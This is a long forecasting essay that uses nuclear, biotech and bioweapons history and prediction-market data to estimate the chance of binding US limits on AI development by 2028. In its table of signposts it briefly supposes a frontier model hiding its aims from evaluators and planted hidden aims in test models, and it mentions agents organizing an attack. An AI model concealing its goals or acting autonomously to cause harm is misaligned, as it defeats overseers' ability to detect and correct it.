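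### Truman's seven minutes

Truman consulted few people and kept the debate secret. After a senator mentioned the Super on television, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. He then asked three officials for a recommendation. Commission chairman David Lilienthal opposed the bomb, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson wanted it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had the deciding vote. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer but couldn't see how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

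The three met twice as a group. On January 31, 1950, they recommended that work on the Super proceed, and Lilienthal reluctantly went along. Their meeting with Truman lasted seven minutes. Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, writes that Truman had already decided and asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved and 18 percent did not. But about half of them would have preferred that Truman try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, which he did not do.

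Truman's three advisers had recommended going only as far as a test. Acheson had wanted them to say explicitly that Truman should put off any decision about production, but he gave in when Johnson objected. Less than six weeks later, on March 10, Truman approved an all-out program to develop and produce the bomb (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Hydrogen Bomb*, 2014). By then he also knew that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, had been spying for the Soviet Union. This history is a reason to doubt that a company that promises to build a dangerous model first and decide later whether to use it will give the later decision much thought.

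Scientists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb soon helped develop it. The physicist Hans Bethe refused to join the project in 1949 but worked on it after the Korean War began, and Fermi helped with the calculations. In 1951 Oppenheimer hosted the meeting at which scientists agreed that a new design would probably work.

### Could the United States have held back?

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that was partly thermonuclear in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

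Herbert York, who had run an American nuclear weapons laboratory, later argued that renouncing the Super would have been safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he imagines the United States holding back while the Soviet Union goes ahead. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still succeeds in 1955, but its 1953 test prompts an American crash program that succeeds between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal. York thought the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer without an American test to show that a better design existed.

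York also saw some chance, though well under 50 percent, that a delay would have let later leaders agree to ban the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, was more pessimistic. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and tried to exploit it. Even if Sakharov was right, the United States might have been safe without the Super, because it had so many atomic bombs.

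### How well the case fits AI

Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb closely matches the forecast in some ways. The people who understood the technology best had clearly warned him. He discussed the decision in secret with a small group, and fear of the Soviet Union mattered more than any careful study of what the weapon would achieve. Nobody asked the Soviets whether they would stop, just as Washington hasn't publicly offered Beijing mutual limits on AI training.

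Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb is weak evidence about what leaders would do if they believed that building a technology could itself be fatal. A president could fear the bomb and still build it, planning never to use it.

Two other differences suggest that restraint over AI would be harder. The government owned the nuclear program, so no company stood to lose trillions of dollars if Truman decided against the hydrogen bomb. The United States could also have continued to rely on its atomic bombs. A president who expects superintelligence to give China a decisive advantage may think that nothing the country already has would protect it.

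### When the original rival was gone

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began because its scientists feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The scientists tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

After Germany's defeat, the Manhattan Project still had a military purpose because the United States was fighting Japan, but many of its scientists had joined to build the bomb before Germany did. Galison and Bernstein found that virtually none of the project's scientists had questioned the bomb's development before then. American AI companies would likewise still have reasons to continue if China stopped competing, because they compete with each other, answer to investors and have already put in years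 of work.

The project did take one possible global catastrophe seriously. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller's rough calculations suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the earth's crust that would never stop. More careful calculations showed that the reaction could not spread, because the hot material would lose energy faster than the reaction released it. A 1946 Los Alamos report set out the reasoning for the atmosphere.

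Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, was later quoted as saying that he would have accepted a risk of up to about three in a million that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, though Hans Bethe insisted that this had never been a real possibility. Some AI company heads consider a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from AI realistic, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The physicists could check their fear with equations they trusted, and no one can yet do that for superintelligence. The case therefore shows that scientists will investigate a risk of extinction, but not that they would stop if they couldn't rule it out.

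### Who disarms first

In June 1946 the United States proposed at the United Nations to put nuclear energy under international control. Under the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

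The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all countries banning and destroying their bombs before anyone settled the controls. Under the American plan, it would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. The United States would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb, and neither country would go first. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and the United States tested two more in the Pacific within weeks of making the offer.

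By November 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission called the talks a stalemate. One commissioner thought the Soviet test had made the plan outdated, because the plan assumed that only one country had the bomb. The stalemate is some evidence against Anthropic's argument that China will negotiate more seriously with a country that is far ahead. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and that lead was a large part of what the two sides disagreed about.

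### A race against missiles that didn't exist

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting about how many missiles his factories could make.

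By September 1961 American intelligence had used spy satellites to correct its overestimate of Soviet missиles, cutting the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had only four that were ready for use. The United States had more, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the air force and Congress wanted them. By 1970 the Soviet Union had built more than 1,000 missiles of its own.

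The missile gap shows that a country can race against a rival that isn't racing, and may correct its mistake too late to stop the race. If American intelligence agencies overestimate China's progress in AI, a president could start a race that China then joins.

### When people held back

Scientists and governments did restrain some dangerous technologies. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. Scientists kept to the pause until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments and kept the most dangerous ones off limits. The US government issued its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next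 few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

Asilomar resembles what Amodei wants from AI companies, because researchers slowed down together before anyone was hurt. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and it came before there was much of an industry. Biologists who waited mainly lost the chance to publish first.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries banned cloning babies, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned one. Heritable gene editing, which makes changes that later generations can inherit, has a similar record, with one known breach. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Few parents want either procedure enough to break the law, and a country that wanted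 more capable citizens would have to wait decades for the benefits.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel to a military race. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before there was any treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries then agreed to ban them in the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 but included no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth in 1992.

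The United States had given up biological weapons while its rival went on building them, which is the kind of outcome opponents of an AI pause fear. The cheating did the United States no serious harm because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. This nuclear deterrent also explains why Nixon could renounce biological weapons without putting the country at serious risk.

### Katja Grace's list

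Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people greatly exaggerate how hard it is to stop a valuable technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that she thinks people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. The United States, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

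She also points out that countries often become cautious without signing a treaty. They all became wary of human genetic engineering, for example, because their people had similar worries and scientists cared what colleagues abroad thought of them.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what some of this restraint has cost:

| Technology | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
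| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines faster | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in all |

These are only orders of magnitude, but they make it hard to argue that nobody ever gives up a trillion dollars out of caution.

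The best reply is that few of these technologies offered a decisive advantage over rivals, and governments find it much easier to forgo a benefit than to let a rival have power over them. When Germany closed its nuclear power stations, it didn't have to fear that France would use cheap electricity to dominate it. Forgoing a vaccine trial may lead to deaths, but it doesn't threaten a country's independence.

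Grace answers that an AI likely to kill its builders offers them no advantage, so they have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. This is convincing if the risk is close to certain. Her examples are therefore most relevant if leaders come to believe the strongest warnings, and much less relevant if they think AI is dangerous but probably controllable.

*Efficacy of AI Activism*, which is based on six short case studies, rejects general-purpose technologies as a guide to whether people could restrain AI, although many people compare AI with electricity or the steam engine, which nobody stopped. Rejecting them seems right for superintelligence, because countries could ban it while continuing to use weaker AI, just as they ban the cloning of babies without banning cell biology.

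### What the cases add up to

| Case | Danger known beforehand? | Rival feared? | Expected gain | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb after Germany's defeat, 1945 | Partly | Japan, but not as a nuclear rival | Victory and postwar power | None | Work continued |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Control of the strongest weapon | Proposed | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Yes | Yes | A much stronger weapon | Tests probably detectable | Race |
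| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Yes | Yes, mistakenly | Protection from attack | Satellites from 1960 | Race |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Suspected | Only other laboratories | Scientific discoveries | Mostly trust | Short pause, then rules |
| Cloning and gene editing of babies | Yes | Hardly | Small | Weak | Restraint, with one known breach |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Yes | Yes | Small for a nuclear power | None | The US stopped and the Soviet Union cheated |

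If the biological weapons case counts as half a success, restraint held in 2.5 of the seven cases, or 36 percent. But that base rate depends heavily on which cases belong in the comparison:

| Cases counted | Restraint held | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2.5 of 7 | 36% |
| All seven, plus the three AI Impacts cases | 5.5 of 10 | 55% |
| Only those with a large expected military gain | 0 of 4 | 0% |
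| Those four, plus the 1972 treaty on missile defense | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Adding the AI Impacts cases makes restraint look too common, because the organization looked for technologies that people had held back from and didn't count those that people built despite good reason to stop. Counting only the cases with large military gains makes restraint look too rare. All four of those cases are about nuclear weapons and involve the same government within 16 years, so they are closer to one case than to four independent ones.

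Four cases without a success are too few to put the chance at zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one in six, or about 17 percent. Including the missile defense treaty raises that to two in seven, or about 29 percent. For government restraint at level 3 or 4, a forecaster could reasonably start between those figures if leaders see superintelligence mainly as a source of military power, and higher if they see it as a hazardous industry.

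Even the lower range may be generous, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting missile defenses only after both had built thousands of nuclear weapons and begun building those defenses. The treaty was still useful because nobody had started a nuclear war in the meantime. An agreement on superintelligence that came equally late might come after the harm it was meant to prevent.

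## What forecasters expect and how new evidence should move the estimate

The 17 to 29 percent range from the nuclear cases is not tied to a date. Forecasters have given dated probabilities for parts of the question, such as whether companies will pause, Washington will restrict a model, or China will sign a treaty. Most of them were predicting outcomes that are easier to achieve or less clearly defined than a binding limit on development.

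### A one-in-five chance of a year's delay

The closest forecast comes from a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization. The panel gives a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing will cause a delay of a year or more in the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts, according to a December 8 post by Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. That figure includes voluntary pacing by companies, so the chance that US government rules alone will cause such a delay can't be higher. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the panel thinks a delay of even one year is unlikely.

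Oscar combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's timelines, which assume no pacing, and found that the median date moved back by seven to nine months. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether this AI would otherwise arrive soon or late. That is doubtful, because a later arrival gives governments more time to act. If this AI would otherwise arrive soon, the chance of a year's delay is probably below 19 percent.

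### Who would run the project

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AI development. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop, held no later than 2025, in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the probability of this. The organizers asked them to assume that an AI system that makes leading teams' research on better algorithms ten times as fast is first built in the United States by the end of 2035.

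On average, participants gave a 34 percent chance that the government would lead the project, meaning it would decide when training starts and stops and acquire the finished model. Their average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. The most likely arrangement was a consortium of several laboratories, at 14 percent, followed by a contract with one company, at 9 percent. If the government led the project, they gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying 34 percent by 46 percent gives roughly a 16 percent chance of a government-led project under military or intelligence control.

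The organizers also showed participants 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the most expensive projects but only 23 percent of the notable advances in AI. Giving equal weight to all five categories of innovation produced a 59 percent chance of a government-led project, yet most participants raised their estimates only slightly. Several thought officials would prefer to let companies lead, or would move too slowly if AI advanced within a few years.

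The forecast comes from only eleven people, who met before the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models or created a task force. They were also predicting whether the government would control the project, not whether it would slow down. A government that led the project could stop training with one order. But the participants' most common reason for expecting such a project was the threat from China, which is also the administration's main reason for refusing to slow down.

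### Two surveys that closed in June

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that ran from May 19 to June 10. The institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.

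Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Experts would probably give higher figures now that they have seen how quickly Washington can act. But the event they were forecasting is much easier to bring about than level 3, because any of three governments could cause it and a company could keep training more capable models while it waited for permission to release one.

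Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to new EU powers that took effect in August and to Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model. Others expected a late one, arguing that voluntary restraint replaces government action. If that argument is right, each voluntary delay by a company makes a binding limit a little less likely.

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses to a survey of Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) members and partner institutes, which CFR ran from April 30 to June 16. More than 80 percent of respondents expected international AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. The median score for coherence was 29 out of 100, where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. The score measures how coherent respondents expect governance to be, not how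 likely they think such rules are.

In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked respondents how much each event would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9 percent thought it would make little difference. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, describe this as 70 percent naming an accident as the most likely trigger for change, but a respondent could be sure that an accident would help and still doubt that one will happen within three years.

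The questionnaire also included a question about how likely a binding treaty with verification or enforcement was by 2035, which would be close to level 4. Brandt and Segal discuss only the most likely route to a binding agreement, which respondents thought was a deal between the United States and China. Most respondents were North American, and 41 percent of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Like the security practitioners, they answered before the break-in at Hugging Face.

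### Bets on a pause, a law or a treaty

Kalshi and Polymarket take real-money bets, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without betting. Their prices on company pauses rose quickly. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 85 forecasters gave a 2.5 percent chance that one of the three would pause all its largest training runs for safety before 2026, and none did.

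In June 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 13 percent chance to a much easier event, that one of four companies would pause any AI research, training or development for safety before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI seems to have done so about two months later, when it stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning. On October 10, Polymarket traders gave a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced its six-week delay on November 30. The June price was too low, but the event was too minor to be much evidence about levels 2 and 3.

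Forecasts about American law differ mainly because they are about different laws:

- **Any substantive AI law in 2025.** The final forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was 1 percent, and no such law passed.
- **A new federal safety requirement in 2026.** Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 26 percent in May. A rule that companies must report incidents would be enough.
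- **Compulsory safety checks before January 20, 2029.** The forecast was 35 percent in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). An executive order would count as well as a law.
- **Restrictions on another American model by the end of 2026.** Manifold gave this 52 percent in June, soon after the order against Anthropic. It could happen without any limit on training.

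Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* is the question closest to level 3, because it requires a law that can stop a company from training or deploying a model. The market gave a 69 percent chance of such a law before 2029 but 66 percent before 2030. The second figure can't be lower than the first, since a law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. Very few people had traded, so nobody had corrected the error, and neither figure is useful.

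Forecasts of an agreement with China are just as hard to reconcile. In August 2025, 22 forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16 percent chance that both countries would join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25 percent by 2035. In March 2026, Manifold gave a 23 percent chance of an enforced international moratorium on the most advanced AI before 2034. A moratorium is far more demanding than a treaty that might only monitor development, so it shouldn't be almost as likely. An older estimate, listed alongside Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, gave a 5 percent chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect at the start of 2028.

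In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates that if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, there would be a 15 percent chance of the talks producing a well-designed one. China is behind and would gain from the extra time, but he expects it to be a difficult negotiating partner and expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks. The overall chance of such a pause is lower, because the United States would first have to want one.

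### Forecasts that don't exist

There is no good forecast of an agreement among companies to limit their models (level 2). Metaculus forecasters once gave a 10 percent chance that three or more frontier companies would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026, but that date has passed, and a joint statement would have been enough to count. No forecast with many participants covers binding US limits on development by a fixed date, or how governments would respond to an accident of a given size.

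AI could fill some of these gaps cheaply. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It is still unclear whether they are as good at conditional forecasts, and the most important missing forecast here is conditional.

### A worked estimate for the end of 2028

The following estimate is for binding US limits on AI development, level 3 or higher, in force by December 31, 2028. All its inputs are illustrative, and readers who disagree can replace them:

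- **35 percent** for a serious accident by then, one that harms people or shuts down services they depend on and that investigators trace to AI.
- **40 percent** for binding limits if such an accident happens.
- **8 percent** for binding limits if it doesn't.

The chance of limits is 19.2 percent (0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.08 = 0.14 + 0.052). Nearly three quarters of that, the 0.14, comes from scenarios in which an accident happens.

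The 35 percent looks high compared with the Forecasting Research Institute survey. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 percent by 2031, and the superforecasters' figures give about 18 percent. But a smaller accident could change the law. The Colonial Pipeline attack did far less damage and led to compulsory rules within weeks. The experts also answered before they knew that agents could organize an attack on their own.

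The 40 percent is harder to defend. Most of CFR's respondents thought an accident would make international governance more coherent, but that could happen without binding limits in the United States. On Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave a 78 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient even if AI killed more than a million people. The 40 percent also has to average over early and late accidents. If Congress took eight months to act, as it did with the 1938 drug law, an accident in the autumn of 2028 would come too late to count.

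The 8 percent allows for the chance that Congress attaches limits to a bill Trump needs, or that Trump changes his mind without an accident prompting him. Neither looks likely while he is president, and his term runs until three weeks after the deadline.

This table shows how the answer changes with the first two inputs, keeping the third at 8 percent:

| Chance of a serious accident | Limits follow 20% of the time | 40% | 60% |
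|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.8% | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 35% | 12.2% | **19.2%** | 26.2% |
| 55% | 14.6% | 25.6% | 36.6% |

Even the most favorable combination stays below 40 percent. The central figure is a little over half of the 35 percent that Metaculus forecasters gave to compulsory safety checks over almost the same period. That is reasonable because it concerns a stricter requirement. The central figure also matches the Swift Centre's 19 percent, but neither confirms the other because they measure different things. The Swift Centre panel counted voluntary pacing, set no fixed deadline and required a full year's delay, while a law could reach level 3 and delay AI by only a few months.

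A verified deal with China would bind American developers, so the 19.2 percent chance of US limits already includes it. If a quarter of the scenarios with US limits include such a deal, the chance of a deal is 4.8 percent. Using Alexander's 15 percent instead of a quarter gives 2.9 percent. He counted only a pause that would satisfy most AI safety researchers, which is a higher standard than level 4. He also excluded scenarios in which an accident had changed the US government's position, and a deal is more likely in those.

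The remaining 80.8 percent is the chance that no binding US limits are in force by the end of 2028. This differs from the chance of a race to superintelligence, because companies might agree to slow down without a law, or AI might not advance that far.

### What a bill would change

If the House or the Senate passes a bill that limits AI development, the size of the update depends on how much more likely passage is in futures that end in binding limits than in those that don't. For example, if one chamber passes such a bill in half of the futures with binding limits and a tenth of those without, passage is five times as likely in the first group.

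The easiest way to update is with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

1. A probability of 19.2 percent is odds of 0.192 to 0.808, or about 0.24 to 1.
2. Multiplying by five gives about 1.19 to 1.
3. Converting back, 1.19 divided by 2.19 is about 54 percent.

Under the same assumptions, the estimate falls to about 12 percent if neither chamber passes a bill by the deadline. A forecaster who would raise the estimate if a chamber passed a bill therefore has to lower it gradually as time goes by without that happening.

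The factor of five should be lower or higher depending on how much support the bill gets. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could pass a bill to embarrass Trump, knowing he would veto it. A party-line vote might be only twice as likely if limits are coming as if they aren't, which would raise the estimate to about 32 percent. A bill that passed with two thirds of the votes would be much stronger evidence, because it could survive a veto. With a factor of 20, it would raise the estimate to about 83 percent.

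### Events that would move the forecast

People already bet on some early signs. Manifold has a market on whether official talks will produce a joint US–China technical commitment on AI. The first such talks, in Geneva in May 2024, did not produce one. Polymarket uses the text leaderboard of Chatbot Arena to decide whether China leads in AI, according to Orrery. Users vote there for the answers they prefer, so a model could rank first because it is pleasant to talk to. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reports that in October, Polymarket traders put the chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year at 6 percent.

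The new estimates in the table are rough judgments. Each starts from 19 percent and assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Event | First visible sign | Direction | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accident | Hospitals or power stations shut down, and investigators trace the cause to AI that nobody was misusing | Up | 40% |
| Proof of misalignment | Outside evaluators catch a frontier model hiding its aims, and a rival company finds the same in its own models | Up | 27% |
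| Checked US–China agreement | The two governments exchange lists of their largest data centers | Up | 50%, and close to 100% once limits take effect |
| Change of government | Leading presidential candidates in both parties promise limits on training | Slightly up | 21%, but much more for 2029 and later |
| Financial collapse | A frontier company can't pay for computing power it has ordered | Down | 15% |
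| Stalled progress | Two generations of models in a row barely improve on long, difficult tasks | Down | 12% |
| Sudden Chinese lead | A Chinese model comes first in several independent tests, and US officials say the lead is real | Down | 13% |
| Convincing safety result | Critics plant hidden aims in test models, and a company's method finds nearly all of them | Slightly down | 16% |

Proof of misalignment would move the estimate less than an accident would, because legislators respond more readily to victims than to research. Such proof would matter more to company heads, who can understand the evidence and act on it without a vote. The next presidential election has little effect on the estimate because the winner takes office after the 2028 deadline.

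The effect of a Chinese lead is the hardest to judge. It would probably make Washington hurry, as the Soviet atomic test did in 1949, but a government that has fallen behind also has more to gain from a deal that stops both sides. The estimate for limits imposed by the United States alone might therefore fall while the estimate for level 4 rises.

A lower chance of limits isn't always bad news. If progress stalls, Congress has less reason to impose limits, but superintelligence is also further away. After a convincing safety result, companies might continue because the danger had shrunk, which would not be racing despite the risks. A financial collapse could slow AI more than any law on this list, but it would not count as restraint because nobody would have chosen to slow down.

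### Ten statements are not ten pieces of evidence

Leaders' public statements of worry should move the estimate only slightly. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), and the meeting produced a hotline and more talks. Suppose a leader is 1.2 times as likely to make such a statement if limits are coming as if they are not. One statement then raises the estimate from 19 to 22 percent. Ten statements, treated as independent, would raise it to about 60 percent, which is higher than it would be after a bill passed one chamber. But most of the statements in September came from people who were reacting to the same break-in and to one another, so together they should move the estimate little more than one or two independent statements would.

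Short delays can mislead in the same way. A forecaster who counts each delay of a few weeks as a step towards level 3 will be too optimistic, especially if officials treat voluntary delays as a reason not to legislate.

Larger events are linked too. A stall in AI progress would probably cause a financial collapse, so anyone who has already lowered the estimate for the stall should lower it very little further for the collapse. After a major accident, the estimate is already 40 percent. A frightened Congress passes more bills of every kind, including ones that go nowhere, so a bill passing one chamber would then be weaker evidence that limits are coming. If such a bill is only twice as likely when limits are coming as when they aren't, the estimate rises to 57 percent, rather than the 77 percent that multiplying the odds by another factor of five would give.
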